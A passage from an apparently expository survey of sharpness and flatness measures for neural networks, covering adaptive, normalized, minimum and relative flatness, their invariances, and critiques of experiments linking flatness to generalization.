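For small $\rho$, the formulas from ordinary sharpness carry over with an adjusted Hessian. Multiply the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $|w_i||w_j|$ to get $\tilde H=H\odot|w||w|^\top$. At a minimum,

$$S_{\rm avg}^{\rm ad}\approx\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\tilde H,\qquad S_{\max}^{\rm ad}\approx\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(\tilde H)\quad(p=2).$$

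In the two-weight example, the diagonal entries of $H$ are $b^2$ and $a^2$, and the adjustment multiplies them by $a^2$ and $b^2$ respectively. Since $ab=1$, every entry of $\tilde H$ is 1 everywhere on the curve, including at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. The adjusted trace and largest eigenvalue are both 2.

A weight that is exactly zero cannot move under this definition. For numerical stability, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant $\eta$ to every scale, which makes the measure slightly sensitive to rescaling again. With $\eta=0.01$, the adjusted trace is 2.04 at the first point and 2.21 at the second.

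They also propose a version that scales each weight by the length of the whole convolution filter it belongs to. This version is unaffected by rescaling a whole layer, or a single filter that feeds into batch normalization. It doesn't cancel every rescaling of individual channels, although they present it as doing so. Take a filter with weight 3 on one input channel and 4 on another, so its length is 5. If the previous layer multiplies the first channel by 10, the 3 must become 0.3 to keep the output the same, and its permitted change should also shrink tenfold. But the filter's length only falls to 4.01, so the permitted change shrinks by about a fifth.

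Biases pose a different problem. Adding the same number to all the output biases doesn't change the probabilities, but it makes the biases larger and so permits larger changes to them. Constant scales for the output biases fix this, but constant scales for the hidden units' biases would break the invariance to rescaling, because those biases have to be rescaled along with the weights.

### Letting a PAC-Bayes bound choose the noise

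Invariance alone gives no reason to expect a link with generalization. Kwon and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes bound that contains adaptive sharpness, but its second term grows with $\|w\|/(\eta\rho)$. With a million weights, 50,000 training images, and the values $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.01$ that they use for training on CIFAR-10, that term exceeds 1 unless the entire weight vector has norm below about 0.001. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a real network. Its second term also changes when the weights are rescaled.

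Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, objected that earlier weight-scaled measures had lost their direct connection with the theory. They proved bounds for those measures and used the analysis to derive a new measure, normalized sharpness.

The derivation starts from the two terms of the PAC-Bayes bound, sharpness and distance from the prior. Take one layer with weight matrix $W$, and let $h_{ij}$ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$. Instead of giving every weight the same noise, give $W_{ij}$ noise with variance $r_ic_j$, where $r_i$ belongs to the row and $c_j$ to the column. The expected loss increase is about $\tfrac12\sum h_{ij}r_ic_j$. If the prior has the same variances and is centered on zero, the divergence from it is $\tfrac12\sum W_{ij}^2/(r_ic_j)$. Adding the two, dropping constants and choosing the best scales gives

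$$\sum_{\text{layers}}\ \min_{r,c>0}\ \sum_{i,j}\left(h_{ij}\,r_ic_j+\frac{W_{ij}^2}{r_ic_j}\right).$$

Multiplying all of one unit's incoming weights by $\alpha$ divides the matching $h_{ij}$ by $\alpha^2$. Multiplying that row's $r_i$ by $\alpha^2$ restores both terms, and the column scales compensate for the opposite change in the next layer. Normalized sharpness therefore does not change when single units are rescaled. In the two-weight example, the layer containing $a$ contributes the minimum of $b^2s+a^2/s$ over $s$, which is $2ab=2$. The other layer also contributes 2, so the measure is 4 at both points.

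If every weight had its own scale, the minimum would be $2\sum|W_{ij}|\sqrt{h_{ij}}$, which is built from the same quantities as the adjusted trace $\sum W_{ij}^2h_{ij}$. But a PAC-Bayes prior has to be fixed before training, so each scale chosen afterwards weakens the guarantee. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need a million of these scales, compared with 2,000 if each row and column had one.

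Tsuzuku and colleagues report that normalized sharpness correlates better with generalization than earlier measures do. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the reported correlation as high for residual networks on CIFAR-10. Normalized sharpness is harder to compute than adaptive sharpness because it requires estimating the whole diagonal of the Hessian and then optimizing over the scales. The diagonal estimates are noisy, and negative ones can leave the optimization without a minimum.

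### Taking the flattest copy

Another approach is to rescale each network to be as flat as possible before comparing them. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, define their measure as the smallest Hessian trace achievable by multiplying the $D$ layers by positive factors $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_D$ whose product is 1. All rescaled copies of a network have the same smallest trace, so the measure is invariant to this rescaling by construction.

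No search is necessary. If layer $d$ contributes $T_d$ to the trace, it contributes $T_d/\alpha_d^2$ after rescaling. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, and the product of the $\alpha_d$ is 1, so

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{T_d}{\alpha_d^2}\ \ge\ D\,(T_1T_2\cdots T_D)^{1/D}.$$

Equality holds when the factors make all the layers contribute equally, so the right-hand side is the minimum sharpness. In the two-weight example, this minimum is $2\sqrt{b^2a^2}=2$, which is the trace at the flattest point, $(1,1)$.

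The minimum is taken only over rescalings of whole layers, so rescaling a single unit can still change the result. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights $(1,1)$ and outgoing weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$, again with input 1 and target 1. The layers contribute 0.5 and 2, so the minimum sharpness is 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the contributions to 0.2525 and 101, which raises the minimum sharpness to 10.1. The adjusted trace from adaptive sharpness stays at 1. Extending the minimum to the rescalings that batch normalization allows would discard all information about the curvature in the affected weights, because those rescalings can shrink it without limit.

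The main attraction is speed. In a ReLU network, the output scores are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so that layer's diagonal block of the Hessian comes only from the softmax and the loss. Ibayashi and colleagues use this to write the trace for one example and one layer as

$$\sum_{l=1}^{K}p_l\left\|\frac{\partial o_l}{\partial W_d}\right\|^2-\left\|\sum_{l=1}^{K}p_l\frac{\partial o_l}{\partial W_d}\right\|^2,$$

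where $o_l$ is the score and $p_l$ the predicted probability of class $l$. It is the variance of the scores' gradients under the predicted probabilities. Computing it takes $K+1$ gradient passes for $K$ classes. On 1,000 digit images and a small convolutional network, this took 0.33 seconds, against 21 seconds for differentiating twice. The advantage should shrink on data with a thousand classes.

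They compared minimum sharpness with normalized sharpness on networks trained on handwritten digits, with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled. Both measures rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, for fully connected networks and for a small convolutional one. They plotted the results without giving correlation coefficients, and neither measure was clearly better. The comparison may be unfair to normalized sharpness, because they restate it with the condition that the row scales and the column scales each multiply to 1. Taken literally, that condition stops the scales from compensating for the rescaling of a layer. Shuffled labels are also a fairly easy test. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave out such comparisons because changing the labels changes the loss surface.

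### Why larger outputs still look flatter

Scaling up the output layer changes the network's outputs, so none of the invariance proofs cover it. Suppose a two-class classifier has one weight $w$, equal to the gap between the scores of the correct and the wrong class. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the adjusted curvature is $w^2p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.42 for a gap of 2 to 0.28 for a gap of 4 and 0.02 for a gap of 8. Adaptive sharpness, like ordinary sharpness, can therefore keep falling after the training error reaches zero.

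Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed dividing the output scores, or logits, by their spread before computing the loss. For scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ with mean $\bar f$,

$$\tilde f_i=\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j}(f_j-\bar f)^2}} .$$

Logit normalization divides a network's output scores by their standard deviation. Scores of 2 and 0 have a standard deviation of 1 and stay the same, while scores of 4 and 0 have a standard deviation of 2 and become 2 and 0. Doubling the last layer therefore no longer changes the loss. The curvature with respect to the output weights still depends on their size, so for sharpness to be unaffected by this scaling, one needs both logit normalization and perturbations relative to the size of the weights.

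Logit normalization has side effects. With two classes, the normalized scores always differ by 2, so the loss stays constant until a prediction flips, and its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. With ten classes, the normalized loss on an example cannot fall below about 0.28, however confident the network is. Weights that minimize the ordinary loss generally don't minimize the normalized loss, so the gradient there is generally nonzero and can dominate worst-case sharpness at small radii.

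### Norm, radius and batch

Adaptive sharpness is a family of measures, each defined by a norm, a radius, whether it takes the average or the worst case, and how many training examples it uses at a time.

The last choice matters mainly for the worst case. One method finds the single perturbation that most increases the loss on the whole training set. Another draws small batches of $m$ examples, finds the worst perturbation for each batch separately, and averages the increases. The second method gives a value at least as large, since the perturbation is chosen to suit each batch. Kwon and colleagues use batches of 8 when they compute correlations, while Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly use 256.

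To find the worst perturbation, one starts at or near $w$, computes the gradient of the loss, moves each weight uphill by a step that depends on the weight's size, pulls the result back into the permitted region if it has left, and repeats. Because the step size is hard to choose, Andriushchenko and colleagues use Auto-PGD, a method from research on adversarial images that adjusts it automatically. They find that about 20 steps are usually enough. The search can only underestimate the true maximum, so if it gets stuck, the network will look flatter than it is.

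The correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error can change sign with the perturbation radius. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. For worst-case sharpness with $p=\infty$ and no logit normalization, the Kendall correlation was −0.36 at a radius of 0.001 and 0.26 at 0.008. With logit normalization, it was 0.30 at the smaller radius and −0.04 at the larger one.

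Cheng and colleagues also used weight-scaled sharpness in their two-factor tests, and found that the perturbation radius usually mattered far more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. One test paired sharpness with the weight norm in convolutional networks without batch normalization. Among pairs where one network was lower on both measures, that network had the larger generalization gap 61% of the time when sharpness was the trace of the adjusted Hessian, and 59% when it was the largest eigenvalue. When they measured loss changes at a relative scale of 0.5, the rates fell to 3.0% and 5.6%. At that scale the noise on a typical weight is half as large as the weight, which is much too large for a quadratic approximation to be reliable. The small-radius formulas make adaptive sharpness easy to analyze, but they may omit the loss changes that predict generalization.

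### The evidence from the 2021 paper

Kwon and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on a wide residual network (WideResNet-28-2) trained on CIFAR-10. They used all 625 combinations of five values each of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training), and kept the networks with more than 99% training accuracy. The first row below gives the Kendall correlation with the generalization gap over all these networks. The next four rows each give the correlation among networks that differ in only one setting, averaged over the values of the others.

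| Compared networks | Ordinary, $p=2$ | Adaptive, $p=2$ | Ordinary, $p=\infty$ | Adaptive, $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Different batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Different learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Different weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Different dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |

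The overall improvement is large, and most of it seems to come from weight decay. For batch size and learning rate, ordinary sharpness was already almost as good. This fits the scaling explanation well. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and where batch normalization follows, smaller weights mean higher ordinary curvature for the same function. Networks with stronger weight decay then have higher ordinary sharpness even when they generalize better, and adjusting for the size of the weights corrects this.

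The correlations are probably somewhat too high, since Kwon and colleagues chose each radius to maximize the reported correlation. They did the same for ordinary sharpness, so the comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the correlations themselves. The results also come from one architecture on one dataset, and Andriushchenko and colleagues later found much weaker correlations in transformers.

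They also turned the measure into a training method. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes a step uphill to a nearby point of higher loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Adaptive SAM, or ASAM, scales the uphill step by the weights:

$$u=\rho\,\frac{w^2\odot\nabla L}{\|\,|w|\odot\nabla L\,\|_2}.$$

ASAM beat SAM on all eight architectures tried on each CIFAR dataset, though usually by less than SAM beat stochastic gradient descent (SGD). On CIFAR-10, a large wide residual network reached 96.34% test accuracy with SGD, 96.98% with SAM and 97.28% with ASAM. The same network reached 81.56%, 83.42% and 83.68% on CIFAR-100, and a residual network on ImageNet reached 75.79%, 76.39% and 76.63%. SGD ran for twice as many epochs because SAM and ASAM compute two gradients per step. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted, ASAM did worst of the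 three (67.69%, against 69.92% for SAM). The comparison favors ASAM a little, because Kwon and colleagues searched for its radius but took SAM's from the earlier SAM paper. ASAM's accuracy gains are also only indirect evidence that its sharpness measure can rank trained networks by how well they generalize.

### Which transformations does each measure survive?

| Transformation | Normalized sharpness | Minimum sharpness | Adaptive, per weight | Adaptive, per filter |
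|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale whole ReLU layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale a single ReLU unit | Yes | No | Yes | Not in general |
| Scale the weights into one batch-normalized unit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scale the output layer | With logit normalization | No | With logit normalization | With logit normalization |
| Mix units with an invertible matrix | No | No | No | No |
| Change coordinates arbitrarily | No | No | No | No |

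The entries for adaptive sharpness assume $\eta=0$. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that the per-weight version is invariant to the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers. In transformers, one of these invariances is only approximate because GELU, their usual activation function, is a smoothed ReLU and not exactly homogeneous.

Adaptive sharpness does not depend on the units of the weights. When we recorded $a$ in units of ten, the ordinary trace at $(1,1)$ went from 2 to 101, but the adjusted trace stays at 2. Rotating the axes, however, does change adaptive sharpness. If we describe the two-weight network by $s=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $t=(a-b)/\sqrt2$, the adjusted trace becomes $s^4+t^4$, which is 4 at the first point and about 5,003 at the second. The two points compute the same function, but the rescaling that connects them no longer multiplies each coordinate by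 its own factor, so scaling each coordinate by its size does not cancel it.

Attention layers have symmetries of this kind in their ordinary weights. As da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) explain in *Hide & Seek*, parts of an attention layer depend on two weight matrices $G$ and $H$ only through the product $GH^\top$. Replacing them with $GA^{-1}$ and $HA^\top$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the product unchanged. Scaling weight by weight accounts for these symmetries only when $A$ is diagonal. In a self-attention layer whose matrices are all $d\times d$, the symmetries make half of the $4d^2$ weights redundant.

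For example, let $G$ and $H$ be single rows of two weights, with the loss $\tfrac12(GH^\top-1)^2$. The rows $G=(1,0)$ and $H=(1,0)$ give $GH^\top=1$, and so do $G=(10,9)$ and $H=(1,-1)$. A suitable $A$ turns the first pair into the second, but the adjusted trace, $2\sum_iG_i^2H_i^2$, rises from 2 to 362. Larger entries can make it arbitrarily large, just as rescaling did for the ordinary trace.

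## What is relative flatness, and how is it tied to generalization?

The measures in the previous section describe what happens when the weights change, but new data changes the inputs, not the weights. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) found a way to treat changes in the inputs as changes in the weights. They derived a measure called relative flatness, which uses only one layer of the network and does not change when layers are rescaled. They also proved a theorem relating it to the generalization gap.

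### Changing the features or changing the weights

A network can be split at one chosen layer. The layers before it form a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an input $x$ into $d$ numbers called features. The chosen layer multiplies these features by its weight matrix $W$, and a function $g$ represents the rest of the network, so the output is $g(W\phi(x))$. Most experiments choose the last layer.

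Now replace the features $\phi$ by $\phi+A\phi$, where $A$ is a small matrix. Then

$$g\big(W(\phi+A\phi)\big)=g\big((W+WA)\phi\big).$$

The left side is the original network applied to altered features, and the right side is an altered network applied to the original features. So if the loss barely rises when $W$ changes to $W+WA$, it also barely rises when $W$ stays fixed and the features undergo the matching change.

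To get a single number, let $A=rO$, where $r$ is small and $O$ is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Each feature vector then moves by a fraction $r$ of its length in a random direction. At a minimum, the average rise in the training loss is, to second order,

$$\frac{r^2}{2d}\,R(W),\qquad R(W)=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{tr}H_{s,s'} .$$

Here $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W$, the incoming weights of unit $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ is the Hessian block that pairs the weights of unit $s$ with those of unit $s'$. The inner products appear because averaging over all orthogonal matrices keeps only the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. $R(W)$ is the relative flatness, and despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum.

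The invariance proof is short. Multiplying $W$ by $\alpha$ and dividing a neighboring layer by $\alpha$ divides each Hessian block by $\alpha^2$, so

$$\langle\alpha w_s,\alpha w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{tr}(\alpha^{-2}H_{s,s'})=\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{tr}H_{s,s'} .$$

If each unit $s$ in the layer has its own factor $\alpha_s$, rescaling multiplies the inner product by $\alpha_s\alpha_{s'}$ and divides the trace by the same amount. In the two-weight example, the output layer has $R=b^2a^2=1$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$.

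Rescaling the units that produce the features is a different matter. Take two features with values $(1,1)$ and outgoing weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$, again with half the squared error as the loss. Then $R=\|w\|^2\|\phi\|^2=1$. Making the first feature ten times as large and its outgoing weight ten times as small raises $R$ to 25.5. Petzka and colleagues fix this by dividing each feature by its spread over the training set before computing $R$. (They write "variance", but only the standard deviation cancels the factor.)

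Unlike adaptive sharpness, $R$ stays the same when we rotate the features and rotate the weights to match, but it can change under the more general mixing that attention layers allow. For example, with $G$ as the weights and $H$ as the features, the two equivalent pairs of rows at the end of the previous section have $R=1$ and $R=362$.

For a last layer trained with softmax and cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability), $R$ needs no second derivatives. If $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, one example contributes

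$$\|\phi\|^2\Big(\sum_c p_c\|w_c\|^2-\Big\|\sum_c p_c w_c\Big\|^2\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the variance of the class weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. It shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so scaling up the output layer can still lower $R$, just as it can lower adaptive sharpness.

In a linear model with squared error, the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so $R$ is a constant times $\|w\|^2$. This is the penalty in ridge regression, which statisticians have long used against overfitting.

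### Splitting the generalization gap

To connect $R$ with new data, Petzka and colleagues surround each training example's feature vector with a small cloud of nearby feature vectors. They give every point in the cloud its true label and split the gap in two:

$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{\text{loss on new data}-\text{loss on the clouds}}_{\text{representativeness}}+\underbrace{\text{loss on the clouds}-\text{training loss}}_{\text{feature robustness}} .$$

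This split holds for any clouds. If they shrink to single points, the second term is zero and the first equals the whole gap, so splitting the gap doesn't help explain it. The split is informative when the clouds together resemble the real distribution of features, because the gap then depends mainly on feature robustness, which is how little the loss changes when the features change.

Relative flatness approximates feature robustness only if labels are locally constant, meaning that every point in a cloud has the same label as the training example at its center. This is because moving the weights changes the network's answer but keeps the old label. Under this assumption, Petzka and colleagues bound the average feature robustness by $\tfrac{r^2}{2d}R(W)$ plus terms of order $r^3$. They bound the other term using results on density estimation. With $m$ training examples and probability at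 least $1-\delta$, this gives, up to smaller terms,

$$\text{gap}\lesssim m^{-\frac{2}{4+d}}\left(\frac{R(W)}{2d}+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt\delta}\right).$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on how the features are distributed. Two networks with different feature extractors therefore have different constants, and the network with the smaller $R$ need not have the smaller bound.

The bound is also very weak when there are many features. The residual network ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer, so with 50,000 training images the factor in front of the bracket is 0.96. Reducing that factor to 0.5 would take more than $10^{77}$ images. Petzka and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on dimension and argue that real data is usually far more representative than the worst case.

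The size of the clouds is a related problem. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, restate the proof and set $r=m^{-1/(4+d)}$. For the same network and data, $r$ is about 0.98, so each cloud extends almost the length of the feature vector from its center. The theorem requires labels to be constant and a second-order approximation to hold across that whole region.

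For photographs, it is plausible that labels stay constant over short distances, since a slight change to an image doesn't turn a cat into a dog. Adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly to fool a network) make sense only under the same assumption. Petzka and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic or at least restrictive in regression, where the correct answer usually varies with the input. If labels vary, their changes can alter the loss in proportion to $r$, while flatness contributes only in proportion to $r^2$, so the labels can matter more than the flatness when $r$ is small.

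The theorem also assumes that each input has one correct label and that inputs with the same features have the same label, so the extractor must keep all the information needed to determine the label. The network must be at a local minimum, and the features must have a smooth probability density. The density assumption is doubtful for ReLU features because many of them are exactly zero for a large share of inputs.

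### Does it track the gap in trained networks?

Petzka and colleagues used artificial data to test the role of constant labels. They drew points from four Gaussian clusters, two per class, and varied the distance between the clusters. For each distance they generated 100 datasets, fitted a linear classifier to 500 points and tested it on 4,500 others. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap increased with distance and disappeared when the clusters overlapped heavily. This matches the theory, but overlapping clusters also make a sample less representative, so the experiment does not separate the effect of constant labels from the effect of a representative sample.

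They also trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with three optimizers and various learning rates, batch sizes and starting weights. Across 110 minima, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the Hessian trace, the weight norm or a PAC-Bayes measure. They then multiplied layers by random factors between 5 and 25 and adjusted other layers so that each network still computed the same function. The correlations for these three other measures dropped sharply, while the correlation for relative flatness did not change. The Fisher–Rao norm, an invariant measure from information geometry, had the weakest correlation before the rescaling, so invariance alone did not ensure a strong correlation with the generalization gap.

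A larger set of networks gave a result less favorable to relative flatness. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) trained 100 networks of each of three types: two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and LeNet, on CIFAR-10, and a fully connected network on small pictures of clothing. Relative flatness in the last layer correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the generalization gap, while the ordinary Hessian trace correlated positively.

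The loss function may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues trained with squared error. In the last layer, the curvature of this loss does not depend on the predictions, so $R$ is the squared weight norm times the average squared length of the features. It therefore does not reflect the network's confidence. With any loss, it also excludes the curvature in earlier layers.

Their main subject was compression. A network compresses its representations, in their sense, if small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. They measured the largest factor by which the network stretches a small input change, averaged over training images, and how much it shrinks small volumes. With $W_1$ as the first layer's weights, they proved that at a minimum with zero squared error, the average stretching factor is at most

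$$\|W_1\|\,\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_i\frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}H}.$$

The proof uses the same exchange between inputs and weights as relative flatness, but at the first layer. Ordinary sharpness correlated with both kinds of compression in all the experiments, while relative flatness did not correlate significantly with either. This is understandable because the exchange connects each layer's flatness to that layer's own inputs. Flatness in the last layer concerns changes to the final features, so it is a poor guide to how much the earlier layers amplify a change to the image.

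### Using grokking to test for causation

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generalization requires flatness by studying grokking, where fitting the training data and generalizing happen at different times. In grokking, a network memorizes its training set, performs badly on other examples for a long time, and then starts to generalize.

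Han and colleagues wanted to separate flatness from neural collapse, another pattern that often appears late in training. Under neural collapse, the last-layer features of all examples in a class converge on one point, and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible. They measured collapse by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centers, so a low value means strong collapse.

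A small transformer learned modular arithmetic with half of the examples held out. The collapse measure began to fall during memorization, while the relative flatness measure stayed high until about the time the network began to generalize, when both fell sharply. This timing is consistent with flatness playing a special role in generalization, but generalization could equally cause flatness, or both could depend on something else.

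They first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the loss that rewarded loose, poorly separated classes. Collapse disappeared, but validation accuracy and relative flatness hardly changed. This is good evidence that strong collapse is unnecessary, at least in this setting. But the method worked only in a narrow range. Making the term ten times as strong wrecked training, and at its original strength it did not prevent collapse when they added randomly shifted and mirrored images.

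For flatness, they rewarded sharpness instead. Computing $R$ throughout training is costly in general, so they used a simpler upper bound for the last layer:

$$B=\|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big),$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $1-\|p\|^2$ is largest when they are all equal. Subtracting a multiple of $B$ from the loss pushes the network towards large weights and uncertain predictions. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the features' length at 1 and capped $\|W\|$. They removed the sharpness term partway through. The highest possible $B$ below follows from the cap and the number of classes.

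| Network and data | $B$ with the sharpness term | Highest possible $B$ | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the term | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,210 | 2,250 | 78% | 60% | about 78% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 22,213 | 22,275 | 42% | 38% | about 42% |
| TinyBERT, movie-review sentiment | above 700 | 720 | 44% | 38% | about 44% |
| DistilGPT2, movie-review sentiment | above 600 | 720 | 45% | 37% | about 45% |

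Training accuracy approached 100% in every case, so the sharpness term harmed generalization more than it harmed fitting. On CIFAR-10, $B$ fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.91 at the end. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization and that neural collapse is not.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers removed the sharpness term from the CIFAR-10 run, they also raised the learning rate tenfold, let it decay on a schedule and added weight decay, any of which might have helped. With the sharpness term at a tenth of its strength, $B$ stayed high on CIFAR-10, but validation accuracy was only slightly below the ordinary 78%. That is also hard to reconcile with the claim that low $B$ is necessary for good generalization.

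It is also unclear whether sharpness caused the damage. The values of $B$ are close to their maximum, which requires a weight norm near the cap and nearly uniform probabilities. The sharpness term softens the probabilities before computing $B$, so the actual predictions may have been more confident. Forcing a network to classify its training set correctly while keeping its probabilities as close to uniform as possible may harm its features for reasons unrelated to curvature.

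Han and colleagues also prove that neural collapse leads to relative flatness, which would explain why the two often appear together. The proof relies on confident predictions, because collapsed features alone don't make the minimum flat. Continued training scales up the last layer, which makes the predictions more confident, and $R$ then falls exponentially towards zero.

### When the proxy changes and the network does not

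The upper bound $B$ has a more basic defect. Opazo (September 2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, pointed out that adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes $B$ but not the predicted probabilities. Exact relative flatness does not change either, because the shift preserves the variance of the class weight vectors. But $B$ contains $\|W\|^2$, which the shift can make arbitrarily large.

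For example, in a model with two classes and one feature with value 1, weights of $0$ and $\ln 2$ give predicted probabilities of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. $R$ is then 0.107 and $B$ is 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the probabilities and $R$ unchanged but raises $B$ to 95.3.

In ordinary networks the error is small. Opazo trained five ResNets and compared $B$ with its lowest value among all equivalent weights, found by subtracting the average class vector from every row. $B$ started 10% to 12% above this minimum and approached it under weight decay. A common textbook convention, which sets one class's weights to zero, doubles $B$ on average.

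Rewarding $B$ during training is riskier, because the network can then raise it by enlarging the shared vector. Opazo did five CIFAR-10 training runs with a cap that did not limit this vector, and its norm eventually passed 1,000 in all of them. Han and colleagues capped the norm of the whole matrix, which prevents such runaway growth. But the shared vector could still account for part of that norm, so a high $B$ does not establish that exact relative flatness was high.

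The shared vector also changes how the sharpness term affects the network. Opazo made 45 pairs of models with identical predictions. In each pair, one model had centered weights and the other had weights shifted so that $B$ was 100 times as large. After one training step with the term, the predictions in every pair differed. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, some class probability differed by at least 0.99. With the centered version of $B$, the predictions in each pair stayed equal almost to the limit of numerical precision. The shift is far larger than any in the ordinary networks, so the test demonstrates the flaw but doesn't measure how much it affected the grokking experiments.

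Longer runs address those experiments more directly. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the original $B$ were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than their controls, and they gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the term and made the accompanying optimizer changes. Opazo therefore reproduced the suppression and the recovery. The grokking pattern, full memorization followed by delayed generalization, appeared much less consistently. Three of the five networks memorized the training set without falling the required ten points behind, and the other two fell behind without memorizing it. In modular addition, none of the runs that generalized did so with the required delay of 3,000 steps, and three other runs had not begun to generalize by step 100,000.

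In five pairs, Opazo also kept the reported $B$ about 100 times higher in one member than in the other by changing only the shared vector. The two members of each pair grokked at the same step, so a high $B$ does not by itself delay generalization.

Centering removes $B$'s dependence on the shared vector, but the centered $B$ still isn't relative flatness. On the modular-addition networks, it was between 103 and 108 times the exact value, so a training term that raises it may not raise $R$ much. Opazo concludes that these experiments leave open whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalization, which seems right, but they confirm that the sharpness term suppresses generalization on CIFAR-10.

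Walter and colleagues use the same proxy in a robustness certificate in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. Such a certificate gives a radius within which no change to an input can raise the loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The radius changes with the shared vector because $B$ does. A separate error makes the certificate wrong even for fixed weights.

The two-class example shows this error too. Suppose the training set contains the input 1 three times, twice labeled "class 1" and once labeled "class 0". The weights $0$ and $\ln 2$ minimize the average loss, so the average gradient is zero, but the gradient on each example is not. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, while the certificate's formula bounds the rise at 0.000011. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the certified radius is 0.03, but a change of only 0.01 raises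 the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

This training set has contradictory labels, which Petzka and colleagues' theory rules out, but the error also matters in real networks. Opazo moved the last features of 2,048 test images in five trained ResNets by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The missing gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term. Restoring the gradient term and replacing the weight norm with the largest distance between two class vectors gives a valid certificate for changes to the features. The generalization-gap theorem avoids this problem because it averages over the training set, where the gradients cancel at a minimum.

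### An exact calculation for convolutional networks

Many convolutional networks end by averaging each channel over all positions in the image. Taleghani and colleagues used this to calculate curvature without sampling. Suppose the filter $k_t$ produces the score for class $t$. Averaging its output over all positions is the same as applying it once to the average image patch $\bar\phi$, so the convolution behaves like an ordinary last layer with features $\bar\phi$. For one image, the Hessian trace in this layer is

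$$\|\bar\phi\|^2\sum_t p_t(1-p_t).$$

On a batch of 100 random inputs with 100 filters, this calculation took 0.016 seconds, compared with 1.07 seconds for automatic differentiation and 3.4 seconds for a standard random estimate.

Their flatness measure multiplies each class's term by $\|k_t\|^2$ but omits the inner products between different filters, which relative flatness includes. The measure is therefore not exact relative flatness, even though the trace is exact. Without those inner products, the problem with shared vectors returns. In the two-class example, adding 10 to both weights raises the measure from 0.107 to 47.6.

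To test the measure, Taleghani and colleagues fine-tuned 84 ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seed. The measure's Pearson correlation with the generalization gap was 0.58, and its Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.76. These correlations were 0.49 and 0.44 for DenseNet-121, another convolutional architecture, and 0.08 and 0.12 for VGG-16. The VGG-16 correlations are too low to support the claim that the measure works across architectures. The choice of optimizer may account for some of the ResNet-18 correlation, because networks trained with AdamW tended to be sharper and to generalize worse than those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

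They also propose stopping training when the measure stabilizes. In 40 runs, the measure never met their criterion within 100 epochs, whereas the usual rule based on validation loss stopped training after 40 epochs on average. The longer runs were more accurate (81.6% against 79.7%), but this shows only that more training helped.

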